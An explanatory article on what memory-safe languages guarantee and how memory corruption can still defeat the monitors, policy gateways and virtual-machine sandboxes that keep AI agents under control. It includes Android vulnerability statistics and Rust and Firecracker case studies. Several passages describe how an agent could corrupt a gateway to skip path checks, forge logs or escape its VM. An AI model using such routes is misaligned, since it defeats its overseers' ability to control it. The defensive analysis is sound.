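# Memory-safe languages and the vulnerabilities they leave in AI control software

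## What does a memory-safe language guarantee, and which software keeps an AI system under control?

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it has allocated, stays within the bounds of each allocation, and treats the data there as the expected type. In C and C++, the programmer has to ensure all this. The languages usually described as memory-safe, including Rust, Go, Java, C#, Swift, Python and Ruby, have the protection built in. In June 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged software producers to start moving to such languages because attackers exploit memory errors to break into systems.

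The advice matters for AI because companies now let AI systems run commands, edit files and send messages, and rely on fairly ordinary software to watch and restrict what those systems do. A vulnerability in that software can make the restrictions ineffective, so the choice of programming language is partly a safety decision. Choosing a memory-safe language helps only as far as its guarantees go, and they cover less than the name suggests.

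### How an over-long request takes over a C program

A running program keeps its data in a long row of numbered bytes. An array is a stretch of that row, and a pointer is the number, or address, of a place in it. When a C program writes to an array, nothing checks that the write lands inside. CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter from the textbook of a university security course, has an example that needs only a few lines. Here it is with the names changed, as part of a server that reads a request:

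```c
char request[8];
int authenticated = 0;

void read_request(void) {
    gets(request);
}
```

The function `gets` copies the sender's input, however long it is, into a buffer with room for eight bytes. The flag `authenticated` sits directly after the buffer in memory, so a ninth byte overwrites it. The login routine is supposed to set this flag only after a correct password, but any nonzero value counts as true, so a nonzero ninth byte logs the sender in without the password.

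The damage is worse when the overwritten data is the address of some code. Each time one function calls another, the program stores a return address, which is where it should resume afterwards, close to the called function's own variables. An over-long request can replace that address and make the processor resume at a place the sender chose. The program then runs the sender's instructions with all its own permissions. The Code Red worm took over more than 369,000 machines through an overflow in a web server, according to CS 161.

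Careful programmers add a length check, but the check can fail. In another of the textbook's examples, the program rejects any length above eight. A negative length passes the check, and the copying function then treats the same bits as a very large positive number.

These are errors of place. Programs can also make errors of time, which a guide from Rutgers University calls errors of lifetime. The best known is use after free. A program frees memory that it no longer needs, and another part of the program then reuses it. If an old pointer to that memory survives, the program can read or overwrite the unrelated data now stored there. For example, a pointer left over from a finished request might happen to point into the list of folders that the server is allowed to write to.

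Both kinds of error lead to undefined behaviour, which means that the language definition does not specify what the program does next. The program may crash, but many other outcomes are possible, and an attacker may be able to choose what happens. Compilers optimize on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. According to the SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, these optimizations often make it hard for developers to trace a result back to its cause. Jung (2025) argues in *There is no memory safety without thread safety* that people who ask for memory safety actually want the absence of undefined behaviour, whatever kind of bug would have caused it.

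### How other languages prevent this

Java, Go and Python check each array index against the array's length while the program runs. An index outside the array causes an error, so the ninth byte never reaches the flag. These languages also free memory automatically. A garbage collector runs alongside the program and reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach, so no live pointer leads to freed memory. According to Cox's *Off to the Races* (2010), Go also prevents a program from reinterpreting the bits of one type as another or creating a pointer out of nothing. The NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) lists garbage collection and constant bounds checks among the things that reduce speed and flexibility.

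Rust has the bounds checks but no garbage collector. Instead, its compiler works out before the program runs when to free each value. Each value belongs to one variable, its owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program may borrow the value through references. At any time, either any number of references may read the value or a single one may change it, but not both.

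Brown University's *References and Borrowing* shows why the rule matters. A program holds a list of three numbers and keeps a reference to the third. When it adds a fourth, the list is full, so the program allocates a larger array, copies the numbers into it and frees the old one. The reference now points to freed memory. In C, using that reference would be a use after free, which might go unnoticed for years. The Rust compiler rejects the program because it changes the list while the reference is still in use. The program compiles if the programmer moves the addition below the last use of the reference.

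Memory safety does not depend on one particular technique. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) illustrates this with a small model language in which programmers free memory by hand, as in C. Bounds checks catch accesses outside a block, a unique identifier for every allocated block catches accesses to memory that has been freed, and any illegal access stops the program immediately. This matters for software that guards something, because a memory-safe language very often prevents corruption by stopping the program.

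### The guarantee, with its conditions

Memory-safe languages let programmers bypass their checks because some code has to access hardware or call old C libraries. Unsafe code is code in a memory-safe language for which the programmer, rather than the compiler or runtime, must ensure that memory is used correctly. In Rust, the keyword `unsafe` marks this code and permits five extra operations, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists counterparts in other languages: `sun.misc.Unsafe` and the Java Native Interface in Java, and the `ctypes` module in Python. Go has a package called `unsafe`.

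Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* explains that undefined behaviour is still wrong inside an unsafe block, but the programmer is responsible for preventing it there. A library that contains unsafe code is sound if no safe code that uses it, however badly written, can cause undefined behaviour. Rust's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* gives the example of the standard library's sorted map, which contains unsafe code and needs to compare its keys. If a programmer supplies a comparison that contradicts itself, the map may return nonsense, but it must never corrupt memory.

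The same page sums up the guarantee in one line: "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." For a whole program, which nearly always has some unsafe code underneath, the guarantee needs its conditions spelled out. No input can lead the program into undefined behaviour, provided that

- all the unsafe code in the program, its libraries and the standard library is sound;
- any code in C or another language that the program calls is itself free of undefined behaviour;
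- the compiler, the language's runtime, the operating system and the hardware work correctly;
- in Go, the program also has no data races on certain kinds of value.

Memory corruption still occurs in memory-safe languages when unsafe code is incorrect or when linked C code has undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour in a single C function affects the entire program, including the parts in Rust. Unsafe Rust code is difficult to verify because Rust has no complete formal model of what such code may do, and programmers work from a list that can still change.

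A data race can break Go's memory safety. The Go developers define a data race as a write to a memory location at the same time as another read or write of it, without operations that synchronize the access. Go stores some values as a pair of pointers, one to the data and one to the code that handles data of that type, and writes the two separately. Jung wrote a short program, with no unsafe code, in which one thread keeps replacing such a value while another reads it. Eventually the reading thread gets the data of one type with the code of another, treats the number 42 as an address, and crashes.

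Java also permits data races, but its designers ensured that the worst result is an outdated value. Rust's type system prevents data races in safe code. Jung concludes that Go is, strictly speaking, not memory-safe, while the NSA lists it as memory-safe. The disagreement is small, because Jung grants that Go is far closer to a safe language than to C and that attackers may find faults caused by races less useful than a plain overflow. Still, Go's race detector finds only races that occur while it is running, so keeping a program free of them depends on testing.

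Memory safety does not rule out other kinds of failure. The Rust developers count it as "safe" for a program to deadlock, leak memory, abort, or delete the production database. If the code contains an instruction to delete the database, a correct compiler will produce a program that deletes it. This is a logic error, in which the program follows its code exactly but the code is wrong. Gaynor, in *Defining the memory safe problem*, notes that some people expect safe languages to reduce logic errors too, because they are more expressive, but finds no empirical support for this.

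### Software that controls an AI system

Control software is software that monitors an AI system, authorizes its actions or contains it.

Monitoring software records what the AI system does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It has to capture every action that matters, keep a record that the AI cannot alter, and alert someone who can intervene before it is too late. Developers tend to write it in Python, which most AI tools use, with Go or Java for the services that collect large volumes of logs.

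Authorization software decides whether to allow an action before it happens. It must cover every route to the action, apply the rule the operator intended, and evaluate the same action that the system then carries out. Such software is commonly written in Go, Java or Rust. Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, is written in Go, and the main implementation of Amazon's policy language Cedar is written in Rust.

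Containment limits what the AI system can reach, even when it misbehaves unnoticed. Operators run the AI's code inside a container, which shares the operating system's kernel with other programs, or inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. C and C++ still dominate this layer, which sits closest to the hardware. The Linux kernel, for example, is mostly C. Newer exceptions include Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in Rust, and gVisor, a sandbox written in Go. Even these need some memory-unsafe operations, because code that deals with hardware must ultimately use raw pointers, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

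A tool's security thus depends on more than the language it is written in. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a security property to hold. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise covers hardware, firmware and software. A monitor written in pure Python has a lot of C in its trusted computing base, because the standard Python interpreter is a C program and usually runs on a kernel written in C.

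### Why the AI's own output is untrusted input

In the C example, the attacker was a stranger on the network. With control software, the AI system itself sends the requests, and there are good reasons to treat it like a stranger even though it is the company's own model.

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, reads web pages, e-mails and files that other people wrote. Text in them can steer what the agent does next, so a request from the agent may in effect come from whoever wrote that text. Models also make mistakes, and produce malformed or extremely long output even when no attacker is involved. Developers cannot yet verify that training has given a model the aims they intended. Control software exists partly because of that doubt, so a gateway that assumes requests are well meant does not guard against a case it was built to handle.

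The AI system's skill at exploiting flaws also matters. In tests that Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model succeeded 181 times in writing working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mozilla had already fixed all of these flaws in the next version of Firefox. A parser that has stayed safe only because nobody has made the effort to write a malicious input for it gives little protection against a system that can write one overnight.

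None of this requires deciding whether a given model is malicious. Cloud providers already assume that the programs in their customers' virtual machines are hostile, even though most are not, and the same assumption suits an AI's output.

### A small gateway

Take a gateway that stands between an agent and a company's files. The agent sends a request that names a path and some text. The gateway checks that the path lies in the permitted folder, `/work/reports`, then writes the file and records the action in a log. It might be two hundred lines long. For it to do its job, rather a lot has to be true:

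| What must be true | Does memory safety cover it? |
|---|---|
| No request, however long or malformed, can corrupt the gateway's memory | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Requests that arrive together cannot corrupt each other's data in memory | Yes in Rust and Java; in Go only without data races |
| The path check and the operating system agree on where a path leads | No |
| The location that passed the check is still the same when the write happens | No |
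| The operator chose the right folder and the right rule | No |
| The agent has no other way to write files | No |
| If the gateway stops, the agent's writing stops as well | No |
| Every write leaves a log entry that the agent cannot forge or delete | Only against forgery through memory corruption |
| Somebody reads the log in time to act on it | No |
| The gateway's libraries contain no malicious code | No |
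| The compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware work correctly | No; the guarantee depends on it |

The faulty path check is an ordinary mistake that memory safety does not prevent. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `/work/reports/../payroll` starts with the name of the permitted folder but leads outside it. A check that compares only the beginning of the path will let it through, in Rust as in C. The row below it describes a check-then-use race, in which something changes between the check and the write, and the gateway puts the file in the wrong place. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* explains that such a race cannot violate memory safety on its own.

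Counting rows would understate the importance of memory safety, though, because an agent that can corrupt the gateway's memory may be able to take over the whole process. It could then skip the path check rather than fool it, write wherever the gateway has permission to write, and put anything in the log.

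## How much do memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities?

Moving a C program to a memory-safe language would probably prevent around two-thirds of its serious vulnerabilities, while a service already written in Python or Java would gain almost nothing. Both estimates come from multiplying the share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors by the fraction of those errors that the new language prevents. Google's Android is the best-documented case for both factors, although its headline ratio of a thousand to one compares rather different bodies of code.

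### Where the 70% figure comes from

In 2019, Microsoft attributed about 70% of its security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Researchers still cite this figure, for example in *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025). Google found the same share among serious security bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, according to the security blog ThreatDown. Google (2022) reported that memory errors had accounted for more than 65% of vulnerabilities in its own products and across the industry for over a decade.

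These numbers describe very large bodies of mostly C and C++ code as it stood then, and they don't apply to software in general. At least one is still cited after going out of date. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) lists Android among the systems where memory errors account for more than 70% of reported vulnerabilities, although Google had already reported a share of 24% for 2024.

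### Android's record

Around 2019, the Android team began to shift new development to memory-safe languages: Java, Kotlin and, from Android 12 onwards, Rust. The team left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google's vulnerability counts come from Android's security bulletins, which cover flaws of high and critical severity.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
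|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

The projection for 2024 is from Google (2024), and The Hacker News later reported a count of fewer than 50 for that year. Despite the overall decline, the count rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports. The 2025 figure comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), published some weeks before the year ended. Vander Stoep expected the figure to change little because Android's patches follow a 90-day schedule.

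The monthly totals reported for 2026 cover every kind of Android flaw, so they can't be used to extend the table. Google fixed 129 flaws in March, according to CyberScoop. It fixed 180 in September but only 25 in October, according to *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (2026), from the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 216 for November.

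Memory errors fell sharply even though most of the old code stayed. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, because people find and fix them. If the average vulnerability lasts L years, a fraction e^(−t/L) of the original ones remains after t years. Google observed lifetimes of about 2.5 years in Android and Chromium. At that rate, five-year-old code retains e^(−2), or 14%, of its vulnerabilities, so its vulnerability density is 7.4 times lower than that of new code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software in 2022, the factor is 3.4.

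Most memory errors are in recent C and C++ code, so a team that stops writing new code in those languages gets much of the benefit without rewriting existing code. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years, with new development moving to memory-safe languages over ten years. Memory errors dropped sharply by the end of the simulation, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

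Rust probably explains less of the fall in Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities than is usually claimed. The Hacker News links the whole fall since 2019 to Rust, but by 2022 the annual count had dropped by 138, about three-quarters of the decline up to 2024, and Android contained only 1.5 million lines of Rust. Java, Kotlin and the ageing of the old code must explain a good part of that drop. Google had also added a hardened memory allocator and tools that catch memory errors on users' devices. Google conceded in 2022 that correlation does not prove causation, but argued that other projects had adopted the same tools without seeing a comparable shift.

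### Why a falling share does not mean fewer other errors

Dividing each count in the table by its share gives a rough total for that year, and subtracting the memory errors leaves everything else:

| Year | Estimated total | Memory errors | Estimated other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 293 | 223 | 70 |
| 2022 | 236 | 85 | 151 |
| 2024 | 150 | 36 | 114 |

Between 2019 and 2022, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than 60%, while other vulnerabilities roughly doubled. These estimates are crude because the shares are rounded and the last count is a projection, but they are consistent with Google's remark in 2022 that the total number of vulnerabilities had stayed at around 20 a month.

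There is no reason to expect a ban on new C++ to reduce these other errors. Most of the interfaces that Android apps can reach are written in Java, and Google describes the flaws there as largely logic errors. Bug hunters may also have turned to logic errors as memory errors became harder to find.

The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can fall even if the number of memory errors doesn't. If Android had 36 memory errors again the following year and twice as many other vulnerabilities, the share would drop from 24% to 14%. So a share below 20% for 2025 does not by itself show that the number of memory errors fell that year.

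Memory and concurrency errors make up almost two-thirds of the reported flaws in Rust programs, according to earlier studies that *RustMizan* (2026) cites. In RustSec, a community database of advisories for Rust libraries, memory errors are by far the most common type, with 187 cases when *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* appeared. Those 187 cases, recorded since 2016 across a whole ecosystem of libraries, are fewer than the 223 that Android alone had in 2019. The comparison is rough because the two databases have different rules for what they include, but it illustrates how a high share can go with a low count. Comparing shares alone would therefore make Rust look nearly as bad as C, which is misleading.

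Each type's share of known vulnerabilities also depends on how people search, so it can change even when the code does not. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing the types of vulnerabilities that people discover. Mascellino (2026) reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that those AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

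### One near-miss in five million lines

Vulnerability density, here the number of known memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of code, doesn't depend on how many other errors the code has, as the memory-safety share of vulnerabilities does. By November 2025, the Android platform had about 5 million lines of Rust. The Android team had found one memory-safety vulnerability in that code, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in an image decoder, and had fixed it before any public release. Vander Stoep calls it a near-miss but counts it, which gives a density of 0.2 per million lines. He gives a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++. He describes the difference as a more than 1,000-fold reduction, though dividing the two figures gives about 5,000-fold.

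A single event is not much to base a ratio on, but it's possible to work out how much it can bear. Suppose that vulnerabilities turn up independently of each other, at some average rate. The number found then follows a Poisson distribution, and one can ask which averages are compatible with a count of one:

- If the average were 5.6, the team would have found one or none only 2.5% of the time.
- If the average were 0.025, the team would have found one or more only 2.5% of the time.

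The 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. For 5 million lines, the upper end is 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than 1,000 per million, so luck alone cannot explain the difference.

In the same data, about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks, where one would expect Rust's memory errors to be. If these lines were as error-prone as Android's historical C and C++, they would have contained around 200 vulnerabilities, but the team knew of one. Even at the upper end of the interval, the density of memory errors in unsafe Rust is about 1/36 of that in the historical C and C++. Vander Stoep is not sure why, but suggests that unsafe blocks leave most of Rust's checks on, that programmers keep them small enough to reason about, and that reviewers examine them more closely.

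The Poisson interval accounts only for chance, however. It assumes that the team found most of the vulnerabilities and that the 1,000 is exact. The count of one may rise. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) reports that an AI-assisted search at Microsoft found memory errors in Rust's own core and standard libraries. Still, the ratio would fall to 100 only if people found 50 vulnerabilities in the same 5 million lines, and to 10 only if they found 500.

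### How fair is the comparison?

The figure for C and C++ is probably the less reliable half of the ratio. Google wrote in 2022 that "many" of Android's C and C++ components had more than one vulnerability per thousand lines, and named media, Bluetooth and NFC as examples. These components handle untrusted data and have a poor security record.

The same density seems unlikely to hold for the whole platform. At the 2019 rate of 223 a year, ten years of bulletins would include about 2,200 memory errors, which at 1,000 per million lines implies only 2.2 million lines of C and C++. Android surely has far more, since memory-unsafe languages still made up most of its code in 2024. Either the figure reflects the worst components, or it includes many vulnerabilities that never reached a bulletin. In the first case, the average for all of Android's C and C++ could easily be ten times lower.

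The age of the code complicates the comparison. New code has more vulnerabilities per line than old code, so a count of the flaws still present would put Rust at a disadvantage. But a historical density counts the flaws found over the years, and people have had much less time to find them in Rust. At least two-thirds of Android's Rust in late 2025 was less than three years old. If its average age was about two years, and people find flaws in Rust as quickly as in other code, they would have found between 39% and 55% of them by then, depending on which of the two lifetimes one uses. The true number would be roughly two to two and a half times the known one.

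Known vulnerability density depends on scrutiny as well as time. Google's *Stronger with every update* (July 2026) reported that Chrome's developers had fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, after they began searching the code with AI. One of the bugs had been there for more than 13 years. The known vulnerability density of Chrome's C++ must have jumped, even though the code had not suddenly become worse. Rust's density could jump in the same way if someone searched as hard. The ratio between the two languages' densities would change only if the new search were better at finding errors in one language than in the other.

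The choice of components also affects the comparison, because Google used Rust for hard jobs as well as easy ones. Android's early Rust included the key store, a radio protocol and the virtualization framework. Chrome's developers use Rust to replace what they call "bug nests", such as image decoders and font code, and Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes a Rust parser in a "risky area" of a phone's modem. This selection should make Rust look worse than it is, but two other differences could make it look better. The Rust components were often new designs, and Google's earlier line count included open-source libraries that they depend on, some of which may never handle hostile data.

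Even if all the doubtful points went against Rust, it would still prevent about 97% of memory errors. This estimate takes the upper end of the interval, 1.1 per million lines, and multiplies it by 2.6 to account for flaws that nobody has found yet. It also assumes that the average density in C and C++ was only 100 per million, which is still about 35 times the density in Rust. The calculation is rough and includes guesses, and it does not separate the effect of the language from that of newer designs and more careful review. New C++ from the same teams might also have been better than the historical average. However, the difference between 97% and 99.9% matters very little for the total.

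### Reviews and rollbacks

Vander Stoep did compare new Rust with new C++ in his measurements of the development process. He grouped changes by size and counted only those made by Android's own platform developers, many of whom work in both languages. He also tracked the figures from 2023 to 2025 to see whether the differences would shrink as more people adopted Rust. A line of Rust does slightly more than a line of C++, so comparing changes of similar size slightly favors C++.

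Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. The difference was larger for rollbacks, in which a team withdraws an accepted change because something has gone wrong. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

These controls don't rule out every other explanation. Someone still chooses which projects to write in Rust, and those projects may have cleaner designs. Vander Stoep himself suspects that the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024 came from the team's growing experience with Rust.

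Gaynor had found no empirical support for the idea that safe languages reduce logic errors. Developers roll back changes for all kinds of faults, so the rollback figure is at least a little evidence that Rust code contains fewer mistakes overall. It's weak evidence for security, though, because a permission rule that lets too much through may not break anything, and then nobody has a reason to roll it back.

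### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers rely on memory errors more than vulnerability counts alone would suggest. Google defines a zero-day as a vulnerability exploited before a patch is publicly available. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* cites 72% as the share of zero-days that are memory errors. On Android, memory errors accounted for 78% of the vulnerabilities confirmed to have been exploited in the few years before 2022.

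According to Google, memory errors were 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's 2022 bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. A memory error was therefore about eleven times as likely as any other vulnerability to be rated critical.

As with the gateway, memory corruption can give an attacker control of a whole process, whereas bypassing a permission check usually exposes one set of data and often requires already running code on the device. Google notes that the great majority of the exploit chains it has seen, which combine several flaws, contain at least one memory error.

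More recent data from Chrome, most of which is still C++, suggest that this has not changed much. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* describes a record release in June 2026. More than 100 of the flaws were critical or high-severity, mainly use after free and insufficient checking of untrusted input. For another update that month, SecurityWeek listed 23 high-severity flaws by type:

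| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Use after free | 9 |
| Reading or writing out of bounds | 3 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 1 |
| Insufficient validation of untrusted input | 4 |
| Inappropriate implementation | 3 |
| Insufficient policy enforcement | 2 |
| Race condition | 1 |

The first three rows are memory errors, which account for 13 of the 23 flaws, or 57%. That is below the old 70%, but with so few flaws the underlying share could be anywhere from about 37% to 74%. The count also covers flaws that Chrome's developers fixed, most of which may never have been useful to an attacker.

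### What a change of language is worth

The total reduction in vulnerabilities is

R = s × f,

where s is the share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors and f is the fraction of memory errors that the new language prevents. The table uses the pessimistic estimate of f from above and one that corresponds to Google's thousandfold reduction.

| Software | s | R if f = 0.97 | R if f = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
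| A C program with the historical mix of flaws | 0.7 | 68% | 70% |
| Android in 2025 | 0.2 | 19% | 20% |
| A service already in Python or Java | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Whether Rust is 35 or 5,000 times better than C++ changes the result by at most two percentage points. The result depends almost entirely on s, which reflects what the software was like before.

The reduction also depends on which vulnerabilities one counts. With Android's figures for 2022 and f = 0.97, preventing memory errors removes 35% of all vulnerabilities but 83% of the critical ones. The 83% figure is probably more useful for software that has to withstand a capable attacker.

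The formula assumes that changing the language adds no new errors, which is reasonable for code that someone has to write anyway but not for a rewrite. Suppose a C program started with 100 vulnerabilities, 70 of them memory errors. If all types decline at the rate Google observed, about 14 remain after five years, some 10 memory errors and 4 others. A rewrite in Rust would remove nearly all of the 10, but if its programmers make as many other mistakes as the first team did, it would start with 30 vulnerabilities of other types, more than the old program has left. With the slower ageing that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, the old program would still have about 29 vulnerabilities, so the rewrite would roughly break even. The new flaws would be less severe on average, and a rewrite may still be worthwhile for a component that attackers can reach easily, but the example helps explain why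 Google concentrates on new code.

For a monitor or an approval service in Python or Java, s is already close to zero. Google found memory-safety vulnerabilities to be "exceptionally rare" in Android's Java code, even though every Java process there also relies on native code. Rewriting such a service in Rust would therefore barely reduce the number of vulnerabilities in its own code. In the C libraries it loads, however, memory errors may well make up close to the old 70% of vulnerabilities.

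## How can memory corruption still occur in a memory-safe language?

A program in a memory-safe language can still corrupt memory because some of its code lies outside the compiler's checks. That code may be an unsafe block, either in the program itself or deep inside a library, or a C library that the program calls. Much more rarely, the compiler accepts a program that it should have rejected. Kobzol (2026) writes in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that undefined behaviour in Rust requires the `unsafe` keyword in the vast majority of cases.

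### Mistakes in and around unsafe blocks

The first condition of the guarantee, that all the unsafe code is sound, depends on the people who write and review that code. Unsound unsafe code caused Android's near-miss in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoding library. The error was a linear overflow, in which the program writes past the end of a buffer one byte after another. Google assigned the flaw CVE-2025-48530 so that the patch would get high priority.

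On many Android devices, an attacker couldn't have exploited the flaw because of the allocator, the component that assigns memory to programs. Android's default allocator, Scudo, surrounds large allocations with guard pages, which programs can't read or write. A linear overflow hits a guard page and crashes the program before it reaches other data. According to Vander Stoep, this made the flaw unexploitable every time. The crashes also helped the team find the error, but the crash reports didn't clearly show an overflow, which slowed the response. Phone makers can replace Scudo, however, and a guard page doesn't stop a write that skips over it to a distant address.

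About 4% of Android's Rust is inside unsafe blocks, which makes it tempting to think that reviewers need only read that 4%. *Rethinking Toolchain Design for Rust* sorts 70 memory bugs in Rust software by where the mistake was and where its effect appeared:

| Mistake in | Effect in | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Unsafe code | 23 |
| Safe code | Unsafe code | 31 |
| Unsafe code | Safe code | 15 |
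| Safe code | Safe code | 1 |

In 32 of the 70 cases, the mistake was in safe code. In a typical case, safe code might miscalculate an index, which an unsafe block then uses without a bounds check. A reviewer who reads only the unsafe block will miss the mistake. Of the 31 bugs that began in safe code and took effect in unsafe code, 17 were buffer overflows and 11 were use-after-free errors.

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-68260 from December 2025, also came from safe code that broke an assumption made elsewhere. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, a driver that passes messages between parts of Android. The driver keeps some of its data in linked lists, where each item holds pointers to its neighbours. Removing an item means changing those pointers, which is an unsafe operation because no other thread may touch them at the same time. The programmers justified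 the unsafe block in a comment above it, writing that the item was either in this particular list or in no list.

The comment was wrong. A cleanup function, written in ordinary safe code, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock that protected them, and then worked through the temporary list. Another thread could remove one of those items at the same time, so both threads could change its pointers at once. Safe Rust prevents such data races, but the developers had relied on the comment to justify an unsafe block that bypassed the relevant check. They fixed the flaw by having the cleanup function take items directly from the original list.

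Rudra, in *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*, emphasizes that the flaw did not let attackers take over a system or steal data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said the same when he announced it, and pointed out that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVEs that day. That ratio is weak evidence about the two languages, because the kernel contains far more C than Rust and its maintainers assign CVEs to a wide range of ordinary fixes. The claim that attackers could only cause a crash is more informative, but it is still an opinion about what people can do with corrupted pointers, since Rust guarantees nothing about the program's behavior once the race has happened.

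### A write from inside a virtual machine

The most direct example for AI containment is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor, the program on the host computer that runs virtual machines and imitates hardware for them. Cloud providers used the monitor in production, and its developers had written it in a memory-safe language. But one of its unsafe operations let a malicious guest (the software inside the virtual machine) write out of bounds into the monitor's own memory. Carlini and colleagues judged that a guest could easily crash the monitor this way. Mythos Preview did not manage to produce a working exploit that did more, though the flaw might conceivably form part of one.

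Carlini and colleagues did not name the project because its developers had not yet patched the flaw. On the same day, April 7, 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor written in Rust, in the code that connects virtual devices to the guest. A user with root (full administrative) privileges in the guest could crash Firecracker and might be able to run code on the host. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), running code on the host also requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot configurations. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 contain the fix.

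The two descriptions agree on the type of program, the type of error and the most likely effect. But the match does not establish that Firecracker was the unnamed project, because any virtual machine monitor needs device code of this sort, and an out-of-bounds write is the error one would expect to find there. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of more than 7,000 findings and reveals the project behind each one only when its disclosure window closes. For this flaw, it also published a hash, a short fingerprint of a document, in April. Firecracker remains only a plausible candidate until the document itself is public and anyone can check it against the hash.

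An AI agent could plausibly meet the conditions for exploiting the Firecracker flaw. Operators often give an agent root privileges inside its virtual machine because they expect the machine to contain it. The operator usually chooses the guest's kernel, though, so an agent might find it much easier to crash Firecracker than to do anything worse.

### Libraries with unsound interfaces

A program may contain no unsafe code at all and still corrupt memory through a library that does. Here the condition that fails is the soundness of the library. The following Rust function is unsound. It copies a sequence of bytes into a new list, and whoever calls it supplies the sequence:

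```rust
fn collect_bytes(items: impl ExactSizeIterator<Item = u8>) -> Vec<u8> {
    let mut out: Vec<u8> = Vec::with_capacity(items.len());
    let mut n = 0;
    for item in items {
        unsafe { out.as_mut_ptr().add(n).write(item) };
        n += 1;
    }
    unsafe { out.set_len(n) };
    out
}
```

The second line reserves room for `items.len()` bytes. The loop then writes each byte without checking that it fits, which saves a little time. This works for every sequence in the standard library, because their lengths are correct. But Rust lets any programmer define a new kind of sequence, including its `len`, in safe code. If `len` mistakenly returns eight for a sequence of nine bytes, the ninth byte can land outside the buffer, as it did in the C example with the login flag.

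The caller has made a mistake, but under Rust's rules the library is at fault, because unsafe code must stay correct even when the safe code calling it is wrong. Replacing the unchecked write with the ordinary `out.push(item)`, which enlarges the list when it is full, fixes the bug.

Rust's strict rule for safe interfaces affects its CVE count. In C, almost any function that takes a pointer and a length will corrupt memory if the caller passes the wrong length, and nobody files a CVE against the function for that. In Rust, the same weakness in a safe interface counts as a bug in the library, even if no program has ever triggered it. Kobzol argues that people easily overlook this difference when they compare the two languages' CVE counts.

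By one count, 131 of the 581 advisories in the RustSec database, or about 23%, involve memory bugs. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* reports 187, so the number evidently depends on when people count and what they include. The advisories also vary a lot in severity. RustSec rates out-of-bounds writes in a memory allocator as high severity, but marks several unsound interfaces as only informational. One of these arose because the `os_socketaddr` library relied on the standard library arranging network addresses in memory in a particular way, although that layout was never guaranteed.

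The number of advisories also depends on who looks for bugs. *RUDRA* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches Rust libraries for a few typical mistakes in unsafe code. The program found 264 new memory-safety bugs, including two in the standard library and one in the Rust compiler. These led to 112 RustSec advisories, so a single tool accounted for a large part of the database's memory bugs.

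### Faults in the standard library

The Rust standard library contains unsafe code, and nearly every Rust program depends on the library, including programs whose own code never uses the `unsafe` keyword. In *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library*, Bhargavan, Buyse and Mishra (2025) argue that the library belongs to the trusted computing base as much as the compiler does. They found and fixed bugs in its functions for processing several values at once.

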